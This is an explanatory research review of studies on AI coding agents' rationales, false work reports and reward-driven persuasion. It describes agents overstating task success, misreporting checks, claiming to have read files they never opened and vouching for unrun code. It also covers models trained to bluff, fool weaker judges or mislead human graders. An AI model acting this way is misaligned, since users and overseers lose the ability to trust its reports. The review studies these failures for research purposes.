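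Mao and colleagues didn't test neutral requests for a rationale, which don't accuse the agent of a mistake. Still, a prompt that hints at a mistake, such as "are you sure this is right?", could plausibly cause needless edits. Asking the agent for evidence before it changes anything may be safer. When Mao and colleagues told agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, the share of damaging runs fell from 41.89% to 13.15%, averaged over two models in four agent programs.

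That rule also requires a justification, but the agent has to give it before the edit and back it with evidence from the files. It is hard to judge from this experiment how well the rule works, because every accusation was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have got a perfect score. We would also need to know how often the rule stops an agent from fixing a real mistake.

### The missing comparison

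None of these experiments compared agents that wrote a rationale for a finished change with agents that did not. Two included prompts that come fairly close, but both tested models that are now old, on math or common-sense questions.

One of Huang and colleagues' review prompts told the model to verify its answer "and provide an explanation". GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on the word problems before review, and 91.0% after both one and two rounds with this prompt. With their usual prompt, which asked the model to report any serious problems, it scored 88.0% after one round and 90.0% after two. So asking for an explanation seems to have done less harm than asking for problems, but it didn't improve the score. The differences are tiny, since half a percentage point was one question out of 200. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round with the explanation prompt, and to 41.5%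 after two.

Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to restate its intermediate results and then verify them, which resembles the step-by-step argument that optimists want from a rationale. The model identified the planted error in 7 of 30 problems, compared with 5 of 30 when they just asked it to audit its reasoning. When they gave it a vague warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it identified the planted error only once.

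To test whether writing a rationale helps agents find errors, researchers could randomly assign agents that have finished a change to write one or to stop. The test would also need a third group that rereads the change for about as long without writing a rationale, because GPT-5.5 gained 13 points in Xiang and colleagues' experiment without writing one. If agents that wrote a rationale did no better than those that only reread their work, the benefit would come from rereading.

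## How having to explain a verdict changes the verdict

The closest evidence to a direct test comes from code review. Researchers had models review the same programs several times, changing only what the models had to write about them. When the models had to explain their verdicts, they rejected more correct programs and caught few additional planted bugs.

### Three prompts for the same code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python functions, each with a written description of what it should do. The functions came from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and formed 737 pairs of one correct version and one faulty one. The models couldn't run the code. They judged every function under three prompts:

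- *Verdict alone.* Answer yes or no to whether the code meets the requirement.
- *Verdict and explanation.* Answer yes or no, then briefly explain why the code does or doesn't meet the requirement.
- *Verdict, explanation and fix.* Answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain the problem by referring to particular lines or behavior, then write a corrected version.

Under the third prompt, a model that answered yes had nothing more to write. One might expect models to save themselves the work by accepting more programs, but they accepted fewer. These are the averages, counting each model and collection equally:

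| What the model had to write | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and explanation | 51.0% | 8.7% |
| Verdict, with explanation and fix after a "no" | 60.7% | 7.9% |

The richest prompt cut false acceptance by 3.6 percentage points but raised false rejection by 18.8. The models mostly became more likely to reject code, rather than better at telling good code from bad.

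The averages combine models that responded very differently. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2% when it had to propose a fix as well. Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient when it had to explain. It rejected fewer correct programs (31.1%, down from 35.9%) and accepted more faulty ones (14.6%, up from 6.7%). It became stricter only when it also had to propose a fix.

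Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were complaints that the program broke a requirement the model had made up. This lends some support to the view that models can justify whatever they have said, although here they were defending a verdict rather than their own work.

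### Explanations that contradict the verdict

Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict, regardless of whether the code was correct. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own answers. In 93% of them, GPT-4o had rejected a program and then described it as fine. It found 147 contradictions in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, and in 88% of those, Gemini had accepted a program and then described a defect in it.

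Explanations rarely contradicted the verdict. Each model gave nearly 3,000 answers under the two prompts that asked for explanations, though not every answer contained one. When the prompt also asked for a fix, the number of explanations that contradicted the verdict or were too unclear to support it rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o but fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini.

We would expect a contradiction like Gemini's if a model noticed a fault while explaining but had already given its answer. A newer model has shown the same pattern on patches for software bugs. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, set to high effort, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect, which a developer who read only the verdict would have missed.

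### When the "correct" program is wrong

In November 2026, Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The prompts and programs were the same, but Farrag added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Before scoring the models, Farrag ran the programs through the strongest public tests and set aside those whose labels the tests didn't support. This left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled faulty.

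On these audited programs, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). The explanation alone accounted for 3.4 points. The rate rose for all six models, by 2.6 to 8.3 points.

| What the model had to write | Correct programs rejected, audited labels | Correct programs rejected, corrected labels | Faulty programs accepted, corrected labels |
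|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 10.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Verdict and explanation | 14.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Verdict, with explanation and fix after a "no" | 16.0% | 5.9% | 0.8% |

The corrected labels were needed because Farrag eventually found faults in 79 of the programs that the audit had kept as correct. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which 7 doesn't divide. If a model rejects this program and explains exactly why, the benchmark counts a false rejection.

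Two features of the original benchmark made such errors worse. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one bad program could count against a model several times. Eight supposedly correct MBPP programs that failed stronger tests appeared 46 times in total.

Incorrect labels can inflate both the overall rate of false rejection and the measured effect of explaining. On the audited programs, requiring the model to explain and fix changed 158 verdicts from acceptance to rejection and 22 from rejection to acceptance, for a net increase of 136 rejections. With the corrected labels, the false rejection rate rose by only 2.2 points, or roughly 46 rejections. About two-thirds of the extra rejections originally counted as false were therefore correct, because the programs really were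 faulty.

Explaining looks better than the false-acceptance figures suggest, because Farrag removed the 79 faulty programs from the corrected comparison instead of counting them as faulty. The fall from 1.0% to 0.8% therefore doesn't include any success in catching them. But Farrag searched for faults mainly in programs that models had rejected under the richest prompt, which may make that prompt look better at exposing faults than it was. Faulty programs that every model accepted could still be labeled correct, which would make the corrected false-rejection rates slightly too low. The corrected increase in false rejections is 3.7 points instead of 2.2 if programs that fail only at extreme numbers are counted as correct.

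Bad labels don't explain most of the difference between the two studies. With the original scoring, Farrag's newer models rejected 14.9% of programs labeled correct when asked for only a verdict, and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and fix. The rates in the original study were 41.9% and 60.7%. Farrag also used different sampling settings and system prompts, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Asking for an explanation and fix raised the rejection rate by a similar factor in both studies, 1.37 in the replication and 1.45 in the original.

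The effect may be smaller still in stronger models. On the audited programs, having to explain and fix raised false rejection by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but only 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The increase was 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash and 2.1 for the stronger Qwen 3.7 Plus.

In reviews of real patches, a rejection counted as a false alarm can also identify a real defect. *More Effort or a Different Model?* examined 27 rejections of patches labeled correct. In 18 of them, the reviewer had pointed to a real defect that was also present in the project's official fix.

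### False alarms and usable fixes

Suppose a team submits 100 programs for review, 10 of them faulty. With Farrag's corrected rates, we can work out what it gains and loses by asking for an explanation and fix:

extra false alarms = 90 correct programs × (5.9% − 3.7%) ≈ 2.0

usable fixes = 10 faulty programs × 99.2% rejected × 93.1% of fixes passing the tests ≈ 9.2

False alarms rise from 3.3 to 5.3, and the reviewer catches about 9.9 of the 10 faulty programs either way. The team therefore gets 9.2 usable fixes in exchange for two more false alarms. With the audited labels, there would be 4.9 extra false alarms instead of two. At Jin and Chen's original rates, there would have been about 17, and the reviewer would have caught only 0.4 more faulty programs.

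The team gets fewer usable fixes for each extra false alarm when fewer of the submitted programs are faulty. If one program in 100 were faulty, the team would have 2.2 extra false alarms and 0.9 usable fixes. If 30 were faulty, it would have 1.5 extra false alarms and 27.7 usable fixes.

In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku backed its verdict with claims that a developer could each check in a minute. It rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, explaining that the call for 35 and 21 leads to a call for 14 and 21, which then repeats forever. Its fix moved the remainder to the other argument, and the repaired function returned 7.

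Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs located the planted defect. The judges had the correct and faulty versions side by side, and they passed a control test that used explanations blaming the wrong line. But no people checked the ratings, and the defects were in short functions, where a model has few places to look.

Results on other measures are worse. Jin and Chen found that explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but named the right category of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. Naming the category is a harder and more arbitrary test, because a model can find the faulty line without choosing the benchmark's name for the mistake. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on computer chip designs and found that 94% of correct rejections cited the real defect. But a model that rejects a lot of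 code will catch many faults without understanding them. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained only 41% of them.

A fix proposed for a correct program can break it. After removing the programs that turned out to be faulty, Farrag found that 35 of 121 such fixes (29%) failed the tests or didn't run. If the team in the example applied every proposed fix automatically, it would repair about 9.2 programs and break about 1.5. The team could catch some of these failures by running each fix before accepting it.

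The team might also avoid the extra false alarms by first asking only for a verdict, then asking for an explanation in a second message only if the verdict is a rejection. Farrag suggests this but didn't test it.

Farrag also had one coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of the HumanEval programs with permission to run code. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program. Running the rewrite could show that the rewrite worked, but not that the original was broken.

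### Explaining before or after the verdict

Jin and Chen's prompts all asked for the verdict first, so only the instruction to explain it, which the model had already received, could have changed it. Models that reason before answering are a possible exception, because they could have considered the explanation before giving the verdict. In this respect, the experiment is more like telling people before they decide that they will have to justify their decision than asking them to defend one they have already made.

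Mahmud tested the order directly with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The models judged 114 pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. They gave their reason either before or after the verdict, and the prompt asked either for a short reason or for a step-by-step trace of how the design behaves. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| What the model wrote | Correct designs rejected | Faulty designs accepted |
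|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then a short reason | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Verdict, then a step-by-step trace | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 28.1% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 17.8% | 8.8% |

When the models traced the design after giving a verdict, their answers were longer but no more accurate. Tracing it first cut false rejection by almost two-thirds, but the models also missed more faults. GPT-4.1 mini's false acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%, which would be a bad trade-off where a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm.

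Across the models Mahmud tested, 15 answers gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Gemma 4, for example, called a design correct and then wrote, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR." In cases like this, explaining exposed the mistake, but too late to change the verdict. When the models gave their reasons first, they got all 15 right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found similar reversals in up to 5.5% of comparisons between two responses.

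Models that already reason at length gained little from giving their reasons first. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 97.4% of the chip designs right whether it gave its reasons before or after its verdict.

Earlier work supports this, with some exceptions. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tried prompts that no longer asked for a fix and had the model compare the code with the requirement before deciding. With one of these prompts, GPT-4o recognized 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs, compared with 52.4% when it gave only a verdict. But the experiment included no faulty programs, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

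Explaining a verdict before giving it doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two small models judge answers to medical and scientific questions. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak model can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. An agent that writes a rationale before deciding whether its work is finished could be misled in the same way.

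### Judging code and defending it

The models in Jin and Chen's experiment and Farrag's replication judged code that someone else had supplied, whereas an agent that has just finished a change has its own work to defend. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick with it, but the bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Khullar and colleagues found that models overrated their own faulty patches in the conversation where they had written them. Having to explain made the reviewers stricter, but it could make an agent more lenient toward its own change.

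The richest prompt also required an explanation only for a rejection, so the model had to argue that the code was wrong, whereas an agent writing a rationale argues that the code is right. Asking for a fix may also have hinted that there was something to fix. These features can't be the whole reason for the extra rejections, because the middle prompt in Farrag's study asked for an explanation whatever the verdict and still raised false rejection by 3.4 points.

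Neither study tested a prompt that requires an explanation only when the model accepts the code, which would be closer to a rationale. If models accepted more faulty programs under such a prompt than when giving only a verdict, that would support the view that justifying leads models to defend mistakes. Accepting fewer would support the view that explaining helps models find them. For the results to apply to agents, the model would have to judge changes it had just made, in the same conversation.

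## How often agents' accounts of their work are false

If writing an account of finished work reliably made agents notice their errors, they would rarely describe faulty work as finished and correct. Researchers can test this by comparing the reports agents routinely write with records of what the agents did. The share of false reports shows how often errors remain after an agent writes its report, but not how often the agent catches and fixes errors while drafting.

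### False claims in ordinary work reports

Yang and colleagues randomly picked 500 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, took one work report from each where they could, and compared its claims with the conversation and tool results that came before it. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

The share of reports that contained a falsehood may be a little lower than 37.24%, because some claims that the records didn't support may have been true by luck. But the annotators left claims unresolved when evidence was missing, and some of those were probably false. The sessions came from early adopters working on public code, so the rate may differ inside companies.

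To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had disputed. Some claims fell into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see them all. The search page still asked for only 100. |
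| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after cutting a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained that a tool never prints its completion message in a trial run. The user produced a trial run that contained the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR", but it had written the fix more than an hour after the project merged the pull request. |

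Overstated success matters most here because a rationale also concludes that the change does what was asked. Agents often overstated their success after doing real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes for an existing pull request, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the project's main repository, and the pull request took its code from the contributor's own copy, so the pull request still showed the old conflicts.

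In another case, the user wanted a database to have the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent wrote the code, passed two tests of the indexes, and reported "All tasks complete." However, if a table already had the new type of key, the code stopped before adding the indexes, so the table could be left without them.

The tests in these cases were real, but they did not support everything the agents concluded from them. If the first agent had been required to explain why the tests justified reporting "Done", it might have noticed that it had never looked at the pull request. Or it might have written, without checking, that the upload had updated the pull request.

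The 339 claims all came from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They can't show how often agents make such admissions when challenged, because Yang and colleagues left out every case in which the agent stood by its claim. Relying on users' challenges also affects the shares in the table, since users are more likely to notice a program that still fails than a wrong explanation of why it failed. Yang and colleagues started with 395 such claims but set aside 56 because the records didn't establish the state of the work, so the agent's admission couldn't be confirmed.

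### Claims to have read everything

A claim of completeness is easier to check if the job is to read a fixed set of files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five such jobs. In one, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs. In another, it decides whether a payments service with 221 source files is ready for release. The others are a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. They asked the agent for a one-page brief and told it to report how it had scoped its review.

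Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models in 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if a single line found only in that file reached the agent or a subagent, a helper to which the agent had handed part of the job. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of these, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

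In the most extreme example printed in the paper, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them.

In these runs, an agent's claim to have read everything was weak evidence that it had. Agents read something from every file in only 366 runs, while another 409 agents falsely claimed to have read everything. Even if all 366 agents in the first group had made the claim, it would have been true just 47% of the time.

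This comes fairly close to testing the author route. The agents knew they had to account for their coverage, their trajectories showed which files they had opened, and they could have gone back and opened the rest. In four out of five incomplete reviews, they neither opened the remaining files nor disclosed the gap. But every agent was asked to describe its scope, so without a second group that wasn't asked, we can't tell how many read more files because of the request.

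The false claims also went with worse reviews:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed to have read everything | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. An admission therefore doesn't indicate a better review, but it does give readers a reason not to rely on the review.

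When agents missed a defect, they usually had not seen all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all of those lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The restated argument was valid, so there was no error left to report. The model also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognized a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the one it was given.

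When the model went through the proof and reached the wrong step, it wrote what the step should have been. This is a serious problem for the view that spelling out an argument exposes its mistakes. An agent explaining its own code could similarly describe the function it meant to write rather than the one it wrote.

Getting agents to do more of the work reduced the number of misleading reports, but it didn't make agents more open about the gaps that remained. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or banned subagents. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each group, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. By these figures, about 276 of the 600 reports were misleading without subagents and 183 with them.

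These rates don't apply to everyday work. The researchers made the jobs demanding because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They did most of the design work against Claude Opus, which may have made the jobs unusually hard on Anthropic's models. The agents were also reviewing other people's files, so the experiment measured whether they described their effort accurately, not whether they could judge their own changes.

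### Why another study found only 1.7%

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* gives a far lower figure than Yang and colleagues. It found a bad mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 agents' pull requests, or 1.7%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured a mismatch. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

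similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-types part is high if the agent edited the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The last part depends on whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a bad mismatch.

This formula doesn't test whether the code does what the agent says. If the agent in the index case had said that it added indexes to every table, with tests, its description would probably have scored well because it had edited database code and the tests passed, even though the conclusion was false.

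Yang and colleagues also had the trajectories, so they could check statements such as "all tests pass", which a reader can't confirm from the code alone. Their 37.24% includes every report with at least one unfaithful claim, whereas the pull request study counted partly accurate descriptions as consistent with the code.

The 1.7% is probably too low even for clear mismatches. When the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand, the score had flagged only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. Adjusting for both errors would give about 2.4%. The hand-labeled sample wasn't a simple random one, so the true figure could be higher still.

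The researchers also read 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it hadn't made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or placeholder text. Some of the mismatches look more like abandoned drafts than false reports. GitHub's Copilot agent had the highest rate of bad mismatches, 8.7%, and projects accepted 3.4% of those pull requests. The researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

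Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the work, compared with 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but they would also have rejected unfinished work however it was described.

### Admissions and assurances

Agents also sometimes report that they have failed or only partly finished, and these admissions seem more reliable than claims of success. The best evidence comes from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, who had coding agents build or improve other AI agents. They compared 61 of the final reports with the trajectories, the delivered files and the feedback that the coding agents had received during the work:

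| What the agent reported | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work is partly complete or failed | 21 | 0 |

If both kinds of report were equally reliable, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But finding no contradictions in only 21 admissions is compatible with a true contradiction rate as high as 13%, and the same few models wrote all the reports.

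In four of the nine false reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 called its agent complete and validated one round after an evaluator had given it 5 out of 100 on both practice cases.

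The other 31 claims of completion could still have been wrong. Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if the records contradicted it, so an agent could truthfully report success on the practice cases and still deliver something that failed elsewhere. This seems to have happened often. In the 50 runs where agents built a new agent from scratch, the new agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases the builders hadn't seen, and 20 scored zero.

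An agent's report of failure is more likely to be true than its report of success, partly because a single fault makes "parts of this don't work" true and "everything works" false. An agent that admits a failure has also usually run into one, whereas an agent that reports success may not have looked far enough to find one.

A reader should therefore usually act on an admission that an agent volunteers. The admission can also show where to look. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 disclosed that it had searched certain groups of infrastructure files, including the monitoring files, only for particular problems. It missed the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm in one of the monitoring files.

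An assurance deserves less weight than an admission, and the absence of an admission deserves very little, because most OverclaimBench agents with something to admit didn't admit it. Admissions made under pressure are also less reliable than volunteered ones. Mao and colleagues found that agents often accepted blame for problems they hadn't caused, so an agent that says "you're right, I got that wrong" after a complaint may only be reacting to the complaint.

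Trusting a false assurance can create extra work. In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues followed, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. These figures don't include whatever the user lost before noticing the problem.

### Are newer models more honest?

AI companies publish some figures on false reports in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Digital Applied (2026) describes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 card, in which models had to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic was releasing.

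This huge improvement didn't carry over to OverclaimBench. Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of its 100 runs, and 40 of those 53 reports (about 75%) were misleading. A failing test appears in the session as an error message, so the model only has to pass it on. An unread file leaves no message, so the agent has to compare what it opened with what it was supposed to open. Models may have become much better at reporting failures they are shown without becoming much better at looking for gaps, and a hidden error in finished work is more like an unread file than a failing test.

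Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, though the card's summary gives no rate. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

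OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious kinds of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misbehavior, so they don't show whether false claims of completion fell as much. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, were misleading.

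### Why agents write false reports

An agent can give a false report because of an error it never noticed. In the database case, the agent apparently didn't know that its routine threw away every command. Requiring a rationale helps with such errors only if writing it makes the agent recheck the files.

An agent can also be right about what it did and conclude too much from it. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt. A rationale may be more useful here. If the agent has to name the test behind its conclusion, the agent or a reader might notice that the test didn't use the real program.

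In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes a third cause, "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to look as though it has done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and then claimed to have finished them. The model tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and harder to check for completion. Its reports often included long lists of what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and played down or left out what it hadn't. Opus 4.6 was better but still did this.

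Greenblatt attributes the behavior mostly to habits and motivated reasoning that training had rewarded, and doesn't think the models were deliberately planning to deceive. The post is based mainly on one person's experience with unusually hard tasks. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much less severe within a year.

When Greenblatt asked the model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once, and correctly, that it hadn't. This is the most useful observation in the post because it shows that the model could recognize the work was incomplete, at least once asked, but had left this out of its report. That doesn't fit well with an unnoticed error. But a model that readily defers to a questioner's apparent doubts might also answer "no" after finishing everything, so researchers would need to ask the same question about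 complete work.

Smyth and colleagues chose not to judge intent, and their results could have more than one cause. An agent that reads 215 of 221 files and claims to have read them all may have lost count. Miscounting is a less likely explanation when an agent claims to have read 240 proofs but opened only one. The cause is less clear in the runs with subagents, because the main agent may have believed a subagent that wrongly reported finishing its share.

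What a user should ask an agent depends on why its account is false. An agent that overlooked something needs a reason to look again, and one that concluded too much needs to compare its conclusion with its evidence. If the agent is trying to look successful, asking it to argue that its work is right encourages it to keep doing so. Asking "Which parts of the request did you not finish?" may get a more accurate answer, though none of these studies compared the two requests.

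## Whether training rewards honest or convincing accounts

Greenblatt blamed agents' false reports of success mostly on habits that training had rewarded. If that's right, developers could get more honest rationales by changing what training rewards. But if agents rationalize simply because they are explaining work they have already finished, changing the rewards won't help much. Experiments that train models under different rewards can help tell these explanations apart.

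### How a grader can teach persuasion

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same task, a grader scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model.

Suppose an agent has made the faulty database change and writes eight rationales for it. Four admit that the agent hasn't checked whether the routine runs every command, and four say flatly that the routine creates the tables. The grader reads only the text, and accepts one of the cautious rationales and three of the confident ones. The confident ones average 0.75, above the overall average of 0.5, so training makes the agent more likely to write confidently next time, even though the tables still don't exist. If the grader had restarted the server instead, all eight would have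 scored zero, and training would not have favored either wording.

Training can teach an agent to give convincing accounts rather than honest ones even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Not every imperfect grader has this effect, because correct work also tends to score well, and improving the work may be easier for the agent than improving the wording.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when honesty pays. Their model reads a Python function and can call it correct, which earns a reward b without any check. Or it can call the function buggy and give an input on which it fails, which earns r if a program confirms the failure. On a buggy function, calling it correct always earns b, while the honest answer earns r only with probability p, the rate at which the model's inputs really do expose the bug. To a first approximation, honesty pays if

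p × r > b

One of their models gave a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. They also ran the experiment on logic puzzles and school mathematics, and the share of honest answers ended at more than 20% in every run above the threshold.

Slightly below the threshold, the result depended on whether the reward came from a real check. On one set of logic puzzles, with p × r at 95% of b, models in four runs with a real check began to bluff more, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. In four other runs, a lottery replaced the check and gave honest verdicts the same average reward at the start, and all four models ended up bluffing. A real check rewards a model for getting better at proving its verdict, while the lottery's reward doesn't depend on how well the model does this.

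Rewarding bug reports too heavily also makes models' accounts less accurate. When p × r was three times b, Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with another model as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. These are the results for the larger of the two models Wang trained, with three judges from the same family:

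| Judge's size (parameters) | Solutions accepted, before and after training | Solutions correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so it could have improved.

In one solution that the largest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Its only mistake was in the last line, where it added them up to 31 instead of 41. A person reading quickly might have accepted the solution too, although the sum takes seconds to check.

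### Training that misled people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human graders. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings or from a model that imitates those ratings. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, which is much like writing a rationale. In the other, it wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

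Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but it was hardly more often correct. False acceptance rose sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
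|---|---|---|
| Story questions, grader trained on judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, grader trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, their invented evidence was more convincing, and their arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct work instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Since the task was the same, this suggests the reward mattered.

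Later work casts doubt on the figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The grader had no access to the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

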